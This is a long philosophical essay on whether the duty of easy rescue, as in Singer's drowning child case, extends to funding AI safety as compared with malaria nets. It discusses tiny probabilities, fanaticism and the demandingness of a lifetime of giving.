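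The buttons show that our freedom to choose whom to help has limits, which depend on the stakes. But each button is certain to work, so the example cannot show how much a slight chance of success should count. The essay also calls the principle "completely indisputable" only in the sense that a good person would aim for the best use of their resources, whether or not we call this a duty. Someone could agree with all of this and still deny that it is wrong to ignore AI risk. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, raises a different objection to the argument, based on a puzzle about people whose existence depends on what we do.

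### Counting only people now alive

AI could kill everyone alive today, more than eight billion people, so the case for extending the duty of easy rescue to preventing catastrophe need not rely on future people.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes this case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman founded the institute after winning a Fields Medal and announcing that he would give up research to work on AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

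Gowers says such a reduction is surely worth achieving. He does not say that every mathematician must help, and the 0.1 per cent is a supposition about what the whole profession might do. If a thousand mathematicians shared the credit equally, each would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, still far more than most people could save by giving to charity.

He had felt some sense of duty, though. For some time he avoided the subject because he feared it would bring moral responsibilities he didn't want. He wondered whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years and made no big effort to prevent it. People who doubt that they owe anything to 100 trillion strangers may find it much easier to accept that they owe something to a grandchild.

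The comparison is much closer if we count only people alive today. Suppose, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 per cent, and suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today. The money then saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000 by Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, so they save about three times as many people for the same money. If the risk is 5 per cent, as in the survey of researchers, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the money saves four million lives in expectation, at $250 each. AI safety then saves sixteen times as many people per dollar as nets. Someone who cares only about the living can therefore accept the extension, but only if they believe that the danger is serious and that money can reduce it.

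### If people give, must they give to the best cause?

The arguments so far are meant to show that people must help. In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer makes a more modest argument. He grants that people may keep their money, but holds that if they give it away, they must not waste it. He defends this view with a case he calls Arm Donor. One stranger is stuck on a railway track and a hundred on another, with a runaway train heading down each. A bystander can stop either train, but not both, by putting an arm on the track and losing it.

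The bystander may save the hundred or do nothing, since an arm is a lot to lose. But Pummer thinks it would be wrong to save the one, because the same sacrifice could have saved a hundred. He holds more generally that it is wrong to do something much worse than another available act if the better act requires no greater sacrifice and all else is equal. Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, defend a similar principle, that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for one good when the same sacrifice would have achieved a greater one.

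The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that it seems odd for the bystander who saves one person to do wrong when the bystander who saves nobody does not. Pummer replies that the first bystander deliberately refused to do something much better without sacrificing anything more, while the second has the good excuse of wanting to keep their arm.

Applied to donations, the principle would allow someone to spend £1,000 on a sofa but not on malaria nets, if AI safety does thousands of times as much good as nets. It favours whichever cause is better, so if saving a life costs $12,500 through AI safety and $4,000 through nets, someone who donates to AI safety instead of nets does wrong. Pummer also allows that some causes may be too hard to compare for any of them to be the best, and aid and AI safety could easily be an example, in which case the donor may choose either.

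To cover the distant future too, Pummer's principle must count benefits to people who do not yet exist. Pummer grants that we might do nothing wrong by declining to create many happy people, even if creating them would require no sacrifice and make the world much better. He therefore lets readers limit the principle to benefits for existing people. With that limit, the 100 trillion possible people no longer count in favour of AI safety.

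The philosopher Brian Berkey has replied that few real gifts fall under a duty of this kind. The duty applies when the better gift costs the donor about the same, and donors usually have reasons for their choices. Pummer counts giving up a cause one cares about as a cost. McMahan describes a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people. If the cost of giving excuses her from giving at all, the extra cost of giving to people instead of dogs seems to excuse her from that too.

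Pummer answers that a slightly greater sacrifice does not excuse saving fewer people. If saving a hundred people meant losing an arm and getting a mild sore throat, while saving one meant losing only an arm, it would still be wrong to save the one. This seems right, but it does not cover people with deep attachments, such as a widow who gives to the hospice where her husband died. Berkey concludes that effective altruists must defend at least a moderately demanding duty to give in the first place. Still, the conditional duty may apply to many of the donors in the dispute between aid and AI safety. Someone who has set money aside to do as much good as possible, and has no special attachment to either cause, loses very little by switching.

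### What the extension must assume

For preventing an AI catastrophe to be a duty of the same kind as saving the child, several things must be true:

- A tiny chance of success can create a duty if enough lives are at stake. On the figures above, a £10,000 gift lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion. Pummer's name for a small chance of saving a whole group together is risky diffusion, and he distinguishes it from an ordinary rescue.
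- AI safety contributions lower the risk overall. They must not merely pay for work that would have happened anyway, or speed up the technology they are meant to make safe.
- Very small improvements in the prospects of billions of people add up to a reason as strong as the reason to save one person from nearly certain death.
- People who do not yet exist are among those we can have a duty to save, or else the danger to people now alive is great enough without them.
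- The cost remains small enough even though the chance to contribute comes back every month, and even though most other people contribute nothing.
- The duty to save the child does not depend on the child being close by, or on the accident being a rare emergency.

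## The case that a small chance of preventing catastrophe is not a rescue

Someone who gives £10,000 to a good malaria charity will almost certainly save a few lives. Greaves and colleagues suppose that the same gift to AI safety has a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, in which case the donor will almost certainly save nobody. Some people conclude that the duty of rescue covers aid but not the prevention of catastrophe. They could believe that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and still deny that their own £10,000 is a rescue, because it will almost certainly not change the outcome.

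### Four ways to spread a chance

Pummer uses four cases to test which kinds of uncertainty weaken the reason to help. In Concentration, the helper gives one stranger a 99 per cent chance of survival. In Closed Diffusion, 300 strangers are in danger and the helper will almost certainly save one of them but cannot know which. In Open Diffusion, the helper gives each of 3,000 strangers an independent one-in-300 chance of being saved, much as a donor does by paying for bed nets. In Risky Diffusion, a single boulder threatens 300 strangers, and the helper has a one-in-300 chance of saving them all.

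In the table, "almost certainly" in Closed Diffusion means 99 per cent. In Open Diffusion, the chance of failing to save any given stranger is 299/300, so the chance of saving none of the 3,000 is 299/300 raised to the power of 3,000, or about one in 22,000.

| Case | Chance of saving a given stranger | Expected number saved | Chance of saving nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 99% | 0.99 | 1% |
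| Closed Diffusion | about 1 in 300 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Open Diffusion | 1 in 300 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| Risky Diffusion | 1 in 300 | 1 | 99.7% |

Pummer holds that we have strong reasons to help even when we cannot know whom we will save and there is some small chance of failure. He also thinks it matters little whether the victims are far away, out of sight or within reach of other rescuers. Risky Diffusion is the exception among the differences he considers between the pond and charity. His claim about strong reasons covers efforts that will probably save lives, so it doesn't cover an effort under Risky Diffusion, which probably won't save anyone.

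Closed Diffusion and Risky Diffusion have almost the same expected value, and each stranger has about the same chance of being saved in both. The only difference is that in Risky Diffusion the strangers all live or die together. One could defend treating the cases differently by considering what happens if the helper stays at home. In Closed Diffusion, somebody almost certainly dies who would otherwise have lived, and that person has the same complaint as the child in the pond, even if nobody can work out who it was. In Risky Diffusion, the boulder would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, so it is very unlikely that anyone died for lack of help.

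Philosophers call this an *ex post* view, because it considers the claims people will have once the outcome is known. Muñoz, reviewing *The Rules of Rescue*, suspects that Pummer is sympathetic to it but complains that Pummer's treatment of risk consists mostly of raw intuitions. The *ex post* view doesn't by itself make Risky Diffusion the weaker case. One time in 300, the helper who stayed at home would have stopped the boulder, and then 300 people have a complaint instead of one. We also need a reason to give a small chance of 300 complaints less weight than a near certainty of one.

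### Lowering the odds at the pond

A passer-by with only an even chance of reaching the child still has to wade in, so a rescue does not have to be likely to succeed. The duty does not end abruptly at 20 per cent or at 5 per cent. At one in 300, with one child in the water and a good suit at stake, it begins to seem permissible not to wade in. But if 300 children are on a sinking boat and a free phone call has a one in 300 chance of bringing help in time, the same odds as in Risky Diffusion, it would be terrible not to call.

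In a higher-stakes case from Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for someone's pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek thinks any minimally considerate person would pay, though a few people Kaczmarek consulted thought it permissible to refuse. If most of us would pay, then a tiny chance of saving a large group can create a duty, at least when it costs us next to nothing. Defenders of the view that a small chance is not a rescue would do better to say that a tiny chance gives a much weaker reason than its expected value suggests, one that a cost like £10,000 can easily defeat.

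People also accept duties to guard against disasters that will probably never happen. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives the example of Kayla, who has a cough and rightly takes a burdensome precaution, although it will probably do no good. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that most ways of dismissing work on the long-term future would also undermine the case for wearing seatbelts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo adds that it would be naive to put preventing extinction before everything else if the chance of success were only one in a quadrillion.

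Some of these duties, however, fall on people who create the danger themselves, such as an engineer who builds an unsafe reactor. Most people think we must be more careful not to cause harm than to prevent it. A passer-by who smells gas outside a block of flats is a closer parallel to someone who donates to AI safety. The passer-by did not cause the leak, it is probably harmless, and someone else may already have reported it. They should still ring the gas company. This example supports a duty to take easy precautions on behalf of strangers, but it does not show how much money or effort such a duty can require.

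Another objection is that many small chances can add up to a large one. The philosopher Petra Kosonen gives an example in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper retells. An asteroid is about to hit Earth, and there are many defences that each cost little and are very unlikely to work, but together would almost certainly succeed. If we ignore any defence that will probably make no difference, we launch none of them and the asteroid hits.

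In a variant of Pummer's case, a boulder threatens 50,000 people and there are 3,000 helpers. Each helper can either pull one stranger out of a river for certain or take an independent one in 300 chance of stopping the boulder. If they all choose the river because they think only it offers a real rescue, they save 3,000 people and 50,000 die. If they all go to the boulder, the 3,000 in the river drown, but the helpers have a better than 99.99 per cent chance of saving the 50,000.

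This is a serious objection to the view that a small chance never counts. It bears more on what the 3,000 should do together than on what one of them should do if the others stay at the river, since a lone helper at the boulder will almost certainly fail. It also depends on the attempts being independent and on enough of them succeeding. AI safety projects may share mistaken assumptions, and would then tend to fail together.

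Small gifts to aid raise the same problem. If it costs $4,000 to save a life with malaria nets, someone who gives $10 has roughly a one in 400 chance of saving anybody. Strictly applied, the view would excuse that donor too, and most donors give small amounts. Its defenders could reply that we should add together everything a person gives over the years, or everything that all donors give. The total given for nets certainly saves many lives. But if we judge gifts to aid by their total, we must do the same for AI safety and ask whether the whole effort has a reasonable chance of succeeding, rather than whether one donor does.

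### Ignoring the smallest chances

The bluntest way to give small chances less weight is to ignore the smallest ones. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this "probability discounting" and says philosophers proposed it in response to puzzles such as Pascal's mugging. If we ignored chances below, say, one in a billion, we would still have to phone for help when the boat is sinking, but we would not have to make a gift that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in ten billion.

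Any line below which people may ignore a chance produces strange results. If the line is one in a billion and £10,000 buys one chance in ten billion, then £1 million buys one in 100 million, which is above the line. One donor would have a strong reason to give £1 million, while a hundred donors would have no reason to give £10,000 each, although their money would pay for the same work. People could also change the answer by describing an event more finely. An asteroid impact this century may have a chance worth worrying about, but the chance that it happens in any particular second is negligible. Kaczmarek also cites Isaacs's objection that people who ignore small chances will accept terrible risks for almost no reward. With the same line, they could accept a one in ten billion risk of killing everyone to save a minute's walk.

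Probability discounting may not undermine longtermism as critics want it to. Kosonen argues that the future is large enough to matter most even if we ignore its least likely versions, and that it would be overconfident to treat the chance of space settlement or digital minds as negligible. The effect of discounting also depends on which chance we ignore. Many researchers think the chance of an AI catastrophe is several per cent, which is far above any sensible threshold for ignoring it. Only the chance that one particular donor prevents the catastrophe is tiny, and the asteroid example concerns chances of that kind.

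Kaczmarek would ignore outlandish possibilities rather than improbable ones. Kaczmarek compares the warlord's offer of medicine with that of a shifty man who asks for the same pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, yet most people would pay the warlord but not the man. The spell is outlandish because it could work only if our whole understanding of the world were wrong, whereas snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits everything we believe about the weather.

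An early version of this proposal let people ignore any event that would overturn their present picture of the world. Kaczmarek's counterexample is a home-made device that will destroy the world if one respectable theory of physics is true and do nothing if its rival is true. Someone torn between the two theories must not switch it on, however bizarre such a catastrophe might seem. The final version therefore lets people ignore an outcome only if every theory that allows it is one they hardly believe.

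On this test, a gift to AI safety resembles the warlord's offer. An AI catastrophe does not require magic, and a donation could help prevent one in an ordinary way, for instance by paying for a discovery that a company then uses. Each step may be unlikely, but none requires us to give up our understanding of the world. Someone who accepts Kaczmarek's explanation of why we may walk away from the shifty man therefore can't use it to dismiss AI safety and has to weigh the chance, however small.

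### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Weighing every chance by its expected value also leads to what philosophers call "fanaticism", the troubling view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than a certainty of something merely good. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) imagines a choice about the future of all life on Earth. We can guarantee hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice, or accept a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of something even better, with immediate annihilation if we lose. A fanatic must say that we should gamble if the better future is good enough.

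This conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. Then he offers 100 years at 99.9 per cent of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, because it multiplies the prize by ten and hardly reduces the chance of winning. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that had less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

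Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects must have one of three defects:

- It is reckless, and recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid, and at some point allows us to refuse an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a tiny decrease in the chance of winning it.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

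The most natural timid theories put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. Oddly, the value of saving more people then depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on how many happy lives there have been in distant places and times that we cannot affect. The problem with reckless theories is that they rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above every finite good. A reckless donor might therefore have to abandon AI safety as well as malaria nets to pursue a minute chance of eternal life for someone.

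Beckstead and Thomas's paradox supports the case for AI safety less than it may seem to. If we replace years of life with lives saved, it takes about 23,000 swaps to bring the chance down to one in ten billion, and the prize is then 10<sup>23,000</sup> lives. Greaves and colleagues offer a prize of 100 trillion lives, or 10<sup>14</sup>. Someone could accept every one of the devil's swaps and still think 100 trillion lives far too few to make up for odds of one in ten billion. So people can prefer giving to bed nets without being timid, as long as they want the stakes to grow faster than the odds shrink.

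Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) doubts that we should expect one theory to cover such cases, and compares decision theory with classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails at very high speeds. Expected value might likewise be a good guide to ordinary risks but a bad one to extreme risks. The suspicion is reasonable, but physicists knew when to stop using classical mechanics because its predictions conflicted with their measurements. In ethics we have only our intuitions about cases, and these are least reliable when the numbers are hard to imagine.

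### Caution about one's own efforts

Wanting the stakes to grow faster than the odds shrink is a form of risk aversion. A simple version scores each option by multiplying its chance of success by the square root of the number of lives it would save. Saving 100 people for certain then scores 10, while a one in 50 chance of saving 10,000 people scores 2, even though its expected value is 200 lives. Risky Diffusion scores about 0.06, and Closed Diffusion scores 0.99. The boulder would have to threaten about 90,000 people, instead of 300, before a one in 300 chance of saving them scored as high as saving one person for certain.

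The square-root rule ranks nets above AI safety. Saving four lives for certain scores 2. A one in ten billion chance of saving 100 trillion lives scores only 0.001, although its expected value is 10,000 lives. A cautious helper can therefore accept all of Greaves and colleagues' assumptions and still give to nets.

However, this result depends on what the helper is cautious about. It follows when they apply the rule to the lives they personally save. Someone who is cautious about how the world turns out will often want to spend more on preventing a catastrophe than expected value suggests, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. That kind of risk aversion supports work on AI safety.

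Tarsney raises a deeper problem for caution about one's own efforts. He starts from a modest principle called stochastic dominance, under which we should prefer one option to another if it gives us at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. He then points out that we know little about the value of the world apart from our own choices. For example, we do not know how many animals have lived or whether their lives were good. Even without counting animals, he puts this uncertainty at billions of human lives.

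If the world's total value could fall anywhere in a range of a billion lives, saving one person for certain lifts the world over any given total only if it would otherwise have fallen just short, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. A long shot with a prize larger than the whole range lifts the world over that total whenever it succeeds and the world would otherwise have fallen short. So the long shot is better, roughly, if its chance of success is greater than the number of lives the safe option saves divided by the width of the range. The full result also requires that extreme totals, far outside the usual range, are not too improbable.

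A £10,000 gift might save four lives through nets or buy a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction through AI safety. For that choice, the range would have to be wider than 40 billion lives. Tarsney thinks it is much wider once we count animals. He therefore concludes that almost any reasonable theory of choice, including cautious ones, will often agree with expected value about gifts to reduce extinction risk. Such theories need not agree with it in more far-fetched cases. Any of us might now be carrying an unknown germ that could end humanity, but we do not have to wear protective equipment to work every day.

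Tarsney's argument does not settle what we *must* do, because he assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of every life in it, and he is advising someone who already wants to do as much good as possible. A person pulling a child out of a pond is usually responding to that child, not trying to improve the total value of the universe, and it seems natural for them to care whether they will actually save anyone. But if they bring this attitude to charity, they will sometimes choose an option that gives the world a worse chance of reaching every level of value. If thousands of people share the attitude, they will stay at the river while the boulder kills 50,000 people.

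### Comparing people one at a time

Contractualists, who want conduct to be justifiable to each person, have a different argument for preferring bed nets. They compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. Rethink Priorities gives the example of Amy, who has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people who each have a 1 per cent chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average, and helping Amy only half a death, but Amy's claim is so much stronger than any of theirs that we should probably help her. A child at risk of malaria likewise stands to gain far more from a donation than any one person gains from a slightly lower risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety would be the better choice if the danger to people now alive, and the difference a donor could make to it,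 were large enough.

This argument judges a donation by what each person stands to gain before anyone knows the outcome, not by whether the donor will probably save somebody. By that measure, Closed Diffusion is no better than Risky Diffusion, because each stranger has about a one in 300 chance in both. Muñoz points out that this reasoning creates a problem for aid. A donor might have to choose between giving one man, Alan, a 99 per cent chance of survival and picking two people at random from ten billion, who would then have a 99 per cent chance of both surviving. If we compare claims one at a time, we should help Alan, even though the alternative would almost certainly save twice as many people. Malaria charities also give each of many people a small chance of benefiting, so a contractualist who follows this reasoning should prefer to pay for one identified child's operation, even if the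 same money spent on nets would save several children.

Nets still do much better than AI safety on this measure. If £10,000 saves four children out of a million who might have received the nets, each child's chance of survival rises by one in 250,000. That is 40,000 times the one-in-ten-billion increase that the same gift to AI safety would give each person alive. But Rethink Priorities is comparing two uses of the same money, and it explicitly leaves open whether contractualists must give anything at all. A weaker claim can still count, and someone who could lower everyone's risk with a free phone call would find it hard to justify refusing to any of them.

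## The case that a lifetime of giving is not an easy rescue

Some philosophers object to Singer's argument because easy rescues can add up to a large sacrifice. Saving a life with a free phone call is an easy rescue, but someone who had to make such a call every five minutes for the rest of their life would have time for little else. These philosophers agree that we must save the child in the pond, and many agree that a dying child abroad has just as strong a claim on us. But they deny that we must keep making small sacrifices until we have only necessities left. The objection applies to AI safety as much as to aid, since we can always give more to either.

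### Lisa and the ponds

Timmerman makes the case with a story about "Unlucky Lisa". Her bank calls to say that hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes and will continue until she comes in person to put a hold on it. The bank will not repay what she loses, and if the account runs dry it will seize her belongings to cover the debt. The bank is less than five minutes away, but on her way there she sees hundreds of shallow ponds with a small child drowning in each. Pulling a child out takes about five minutes, so each rescue costs her $200, the cost of saving a life in an example from Singer's 2009 book. Once she enters the bank, all the children still in the water will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

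In an eight-hour day at the ponds, Lisa would save 96 children and lose $19,200. Singer's strong principle requires her to keep saving children until she has lost her house, car, books and art, and to stop the hackers only in time to keep the basic necessities of a healthy life. She can never rebuild, because whenever she earns money she must choose again between keeping it and saving a child. Timmerman thinks that on at least one day in her remaining 80 years, Lisa may surely go to the bank early enough to afford an evening at the theatre.

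Timmerman draws two independent conclusions. The first is that the pond case does not support Singer's principle. When people imagine the case, they assume that such accidents almost never happen to them, so their certainty that they must wade in shows only that they accept making the sacrifice once. The second is that the principle is false. It allows no exceptions, so one permissible evening at the theatre is enough to refute it.

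Timmerman expects people who already believe that we must always do what is impartially best to insist that Lisa must stay at the ponds, but Singer wanted to persuade readers who do not believe this. Others may distrust our intuitions about such strange cases. Timmerman replies that if we cannot trust our judgement about Lisa, we cannot trust our judgement about the single pond either, so the pond gives Singer's principle no support. This reply overlooks a difference between the two judgements. Most of us have given far less than Lisa, so it suits us to believe that she may stop, whereas nobody gains by believing that they must ruin their clothes to save a child.

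The story also leaves people owing a great deal. Timmerman is inclined to think Lisa must save a great many children, though far fewer than Singer's principle requires, and that the rest of us should give as much as we would have to sacrifice in her place. Some of our sympathy for Lisa may come from imagining her spending every day in the water, whereas a donor can set up a monthly payment in a few minutes and then forget about it.

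### Counting one rescue or all of them

Each rescue costs Lisa little, but together they ruin her. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes two ways of counting the cost. On the iterative approach, Lisa weighs $200 against the next child's life and ignores what she has already given. On the aggregative approach, which Cullity prefers, she considers all her sacrifices together and may stop when the total becomes too great.

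According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, letting people give their own interests extra weight does not end the series of required rescues. Suppose Lisa must help only when a child would gain at least ten times as much as she would lose. Each rescue easily passes that test, so the whole series does too, because adding up the gains and losses cannot bring the ratio below ten.

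Sin (2010) applies the iterative approach in *Trivial Sacrifices, Great Demands*. If people in rich countries can easily save the starving, it is wrong for them not to make an easy rescue, and also wrong to stop making easy rescues. They must therefore continue until they have no more trivial sacrifices to make. Sin calls these demands "super-extreme" and expects common sense to resist them, but argues that we have to accept them because the two premises are harder to refute. The series eventually ends, since $200 is not trivial to someone who would go hungry without it. But long before then, repeated small payments could leave a person without the theatre, the piano and the trips to see old friends.

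Cullity tries to show that the iterative approach undermines itself. He starts from the premise that your interest in something can oblige me to help you get it only if it is not wrong for you to have it. A cold man would benefit from a warm coat, for example, but if the coat belongs to someone else and it would be wrong for him to have it, the benefit to him cannot oblige anyone to get it for him.

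He then points out that we have duties to help people with much more than survival. It could be wrong not to bother passing on information that would reunite you with a dear friend, or even to let you miss a flight I could easily help you catch. Friendships, projects and pleasures are also much of the reason it is good for people to have their lives saved. Our ordinary duties to help therefore presuppose that people may pursue these things. The iterative approach starts from those duties but contradicts this presupposition. It implies that anyone with money to spare does wrong by pursuing these things, because the same money could always save someone.

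Cullity concludes that a person may refuse to give more when the total sacrifice is so great that others could be obliged to help them avoid it. Barry and Lawford-Smith note in *On Satisfying Duties to Assist* that he thinks the remaining duties still demand more than many of us find comfortable.

But the argument has a gap. A child with malaria cannot save anyone by giving up her friendships or hobbies, whereas a well-paid adult can save people by spending less on theirs. So it might be permissible for the child to pursue these things and wrong for the adult to spend much on them. In reply to a related objection, Cullity says that what matters is whether a pursuit is in fact permissible, not whether it is wrong in itself. This reply closes the gap only when the person we are helping is also rich enough to save others. Someone who agrees with Sin could consistently drop the duty to help a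 prosperous friend catch a flight and keep the duty to save the child. Cullity admits that he has not vindicated our ordinary judgements, but he has given a good reason to think that nobody can keep all of them and still reach the extreme conclusion.

In "Relief from Rescue", Thomson argues more directly that a duty to make one easy rescue does not imply a duty to make every easy rescue. Some celebrities have so many fans that they could spend their whole lives posing for quick photographs. They are clearly allowed to refuse some requests, even though each photograph takes only a moment and each refusal disappoints someone. Similarly, Augustus, who keeps being offered rich food, may turn some of it down for the sake of his health, although no single helping would give him diabetes.

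Defenders of the iterative approach ask why Lisa may refuse to save the next child if she had to save the last one. The next child will die without her and has done nothing to weaken his claim. Thomson thinks this question is misleading because it implies that anyone who stops helping must find something special about the next person in the queue. A celebrity who has posed with fifty fans does not have to explain how the fifty-first differs from the fiftieth. She may refuse some of them because posing with all of them would take over her life. Examples like this show that small burdens can together make it permissible to refuse, but the stakes are far lower than at the ponds, so they do not show how large the total burden must be when refusing means that someone dies.

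Semrau and Forcehimes (2017), in *Beneficence*, examine several recent attempts to limit our duties by treating each act as part of a series, and argue that none succeeds. One of their worries is that a limit may be arbitrary. If Lisa must save 1,000 children, why not 999 or 1,001? Thomson replies that some limits are not arbitrary, and that we can show that a limit is possible without saying where it lies. This seems right, since a person can know that a 90-hour working week is too long without knowing exactly which hour made it so.

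Both sides can agree that what Lisa has already done sometimes matters. If her arms are tired and a five-minute rest every hour would let her save more children in a day, she may rest. They disagree about whether she may ever stop for her own sake, rather than to save more children.

### A permission that grows

Pummer's account of frequent rescues in *The Rules of Rescue* explains why Lisa may decline to save the hundredth child. That child has as much to lose as the first, so her requiring reason to save him is just as strong. But her permitting reason not to save him has become stronger, because it depends on how much she sacrifices for all her rescues over her lifetime.

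A simpler proposal would set a cap, so that once Lisa had given $160,000, for example, she would owe nobody any more help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she could then let a child drown to save $1. On Pummer's account, the more a person has given or will give, the greater the benefit of a further gift must be, relative to its cost, before they have to make it. Conversely, someone who has ignored many chances to help may have a weaker permission to refuse the next one, which might be why many people feel a need to "give back" when they retire.

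Suppose the person with the piano, who takes home $80,000 a year, gives $4,000 of it each year to a malaria charity, and each gift saves one life on average. After 40 years they have given $160,000, or two years' pay, and saved 40 lives. If we judge each possible gift separately, they have done far too little, because after the first gift each year they could make a second on almost the same terms, and then a third. The $30,000 they spend on luxuries would pay for seven such gifts a year. At that rate, they would give $1.12 million over 40 years and save 280 people.

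If we judge the total instead, the cost is $160,000, and a single rescue at that price would not count as easy. The person might still be obliged to give it, since it is hard to believe that someone may let 40 children die when they could save them all for two years' pay, spread over a working life. But once they have given that much, they have a much better case for keeping the next $4,000 than they had for keeping the first.

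To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people must save a stranger whenever doing so costs less than a limit, which starts at $16,000 and halves with every $80,000 they give. Someone who has given $80,000 must still save a life if it costs less than $8,000, so they must keep giving to the malaria charity. After they have given $160,000, the limit is $4,000 and they may stop. They must still ruin $200 worth of clothes to save a child from a pond, and could refuse a $200 rescue only after giving a little over $500,000.

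On this scale, the sacrifice required for each further rescue keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. This avoids a difficulty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in which no amount of past sacrifice excuses a person from dirtying their clothes to save a life. If there were always someone else drowning in a pond, that rule would again require an endless series of rescues.

Counting future gifts is harder. A 25-year-old might refuse to give now on the grounds that they will give generously at 60. This excuses only people who really will give later, and few 25-year-olds can know that they will.

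### Which sacrifices count

To apply a limit on total sacrifice, we need to know what counts toward it. Barry and Lawford-Smith argue that neither doing a lot of good nor giving up a lot is enough by itself. They imagine a woman with a rare antibody whose blood donations save hundreds of people. The number she has already saved does not excuse her from donating again, because giving blood is almost no burden to her. Another woman gives 15 per cent of her income to save someone who, as she should have known, would have survived anyway. She has given up a lot, but she wasted the money and did not fulfil her duty.

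Barry and Lawford-Smith count money, time, effort and physical injury as costs, and weigh them by how much they should reasonably affect someone in the person's position. A poor person who gives $100 therefore does more to fulfil their duty than a rich person who gives the same, however much the rich person minds giving it. They also count work that a person enjoys, such as that of a doctor who turns down well-paid jobs to volunteer in war zones and finds the work exciting and rewarding. The philosopher Shelly Kagan measures cost by how far a person loses the ability to promote their own interests, and by that measure the doctor has sacrificed nothing. Barry and Lawford-Smith think she has clearly done enough.

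Many people who work on AI safety enjoy it, and some are very well paid. The doctor's example only partly applies to them, because she gave up income as well as time. Someone who would have taken the same job for the salary alone has given up neither. If their working hours counted as a sacrifice, every highly paid surgeon would have done enough too. And if people may stop helping because of how much they have given up, it is odd for doing work they love to strengthen their case for stopping.

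Barry and Lawford-Smith hold that someone who gives mainly to win admiration can still fulfil their duty, as long as they also intend to help. A gift that achieves nothing can fulfil it too, if the donor intends to help and reasonably believes that they will. So a donor to AI safety need not prove that they made a difference, but they must pay attention to the evidence about what works. Barry and Lawford-Smith are intrigued by a much stricter proposal, on which only very efficient giving counts in full. A donor to a wealthy university might then still owe the difference between the good they did and the good they could have done.

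### One gift, yearly gifts or a career

Contributions to AI safety range from an hour spent writing to a legislator to a 30-year career. On the view that we must make every trivial sacrifice that could save a life, a person's duty can depend on how their contribution is divided. Suppose someone could support AI safety with a single binding pledge of $160,000, with $4,000 a year for 40 years, or with $11 a day over the same period. The daily payments are trivial and the pledge is a huge sacrifice, so the person would have to make the payments but could refuse the pledge, even though both take roughly the same amount of money. It is better to judge the sacrifice by the total a person gives, however they divide it.

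People usually judge a career change as a whole already. A musician who considers spending 30 years testing AI systems thinks about everything they would give up, and nobody would tell them that each day without music is only a small loss. Even if the new career would be just as pleasant, they may have another reason to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that limits on our freedom to choose the main course of our lives can themselves count as losses. A musician who gave one concert's fee to AI safety, by contrast, would lose very little of that freedom.

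Letters and demonstrations are a different case, because one more letter will almost certainly change nothing. Cullity treats them as contributions to a project that people ought to pursue together, so he asks how much contributions of that type further the aim rather than how much one more would. His example is a letter protesting a government's policy on detaining immigrants. The aim is important and the campaign needs people to speak out, but the campaign will probably fail and the letter is a nuisance to write. Cullity thinks it is not obvious whether one must write it. A letter calling for stricter rules on AI seems similar, unless that campaign has a better chance. Cullity applies the aggregative approach here too, because someone who joined every worthy campaign would have no time for a life of their own.

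The danger from AI may not last as long as poverty has. If the next five years settle whether people can keep AI systems under control, someone who gives $4,000 a year would give $20,000 in all. Timmerman concedes that even Lisa's "monumental sacrifice" might not seem so counterintuitive if she had to make it only once. A short period of danger therefore weakens the objection from lifetime cost, but it may also increase what people owe while it lasts. A person who can owe $160,000 over a working life might owe much of it within those five years. Paying all of it would take $32,000 a year, more than the donor in the example spends on luxuries. That would also hurt more than giving the same sum over 40 years, so the duty would probably not require the full amount.

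But nobody knows when the danger will end. If five years pass and the critical period is still the next five years, the donor is in Lisa's position after all. The same is true if an engineered pandemic follows AI as the threat, and then some other threat follows that.

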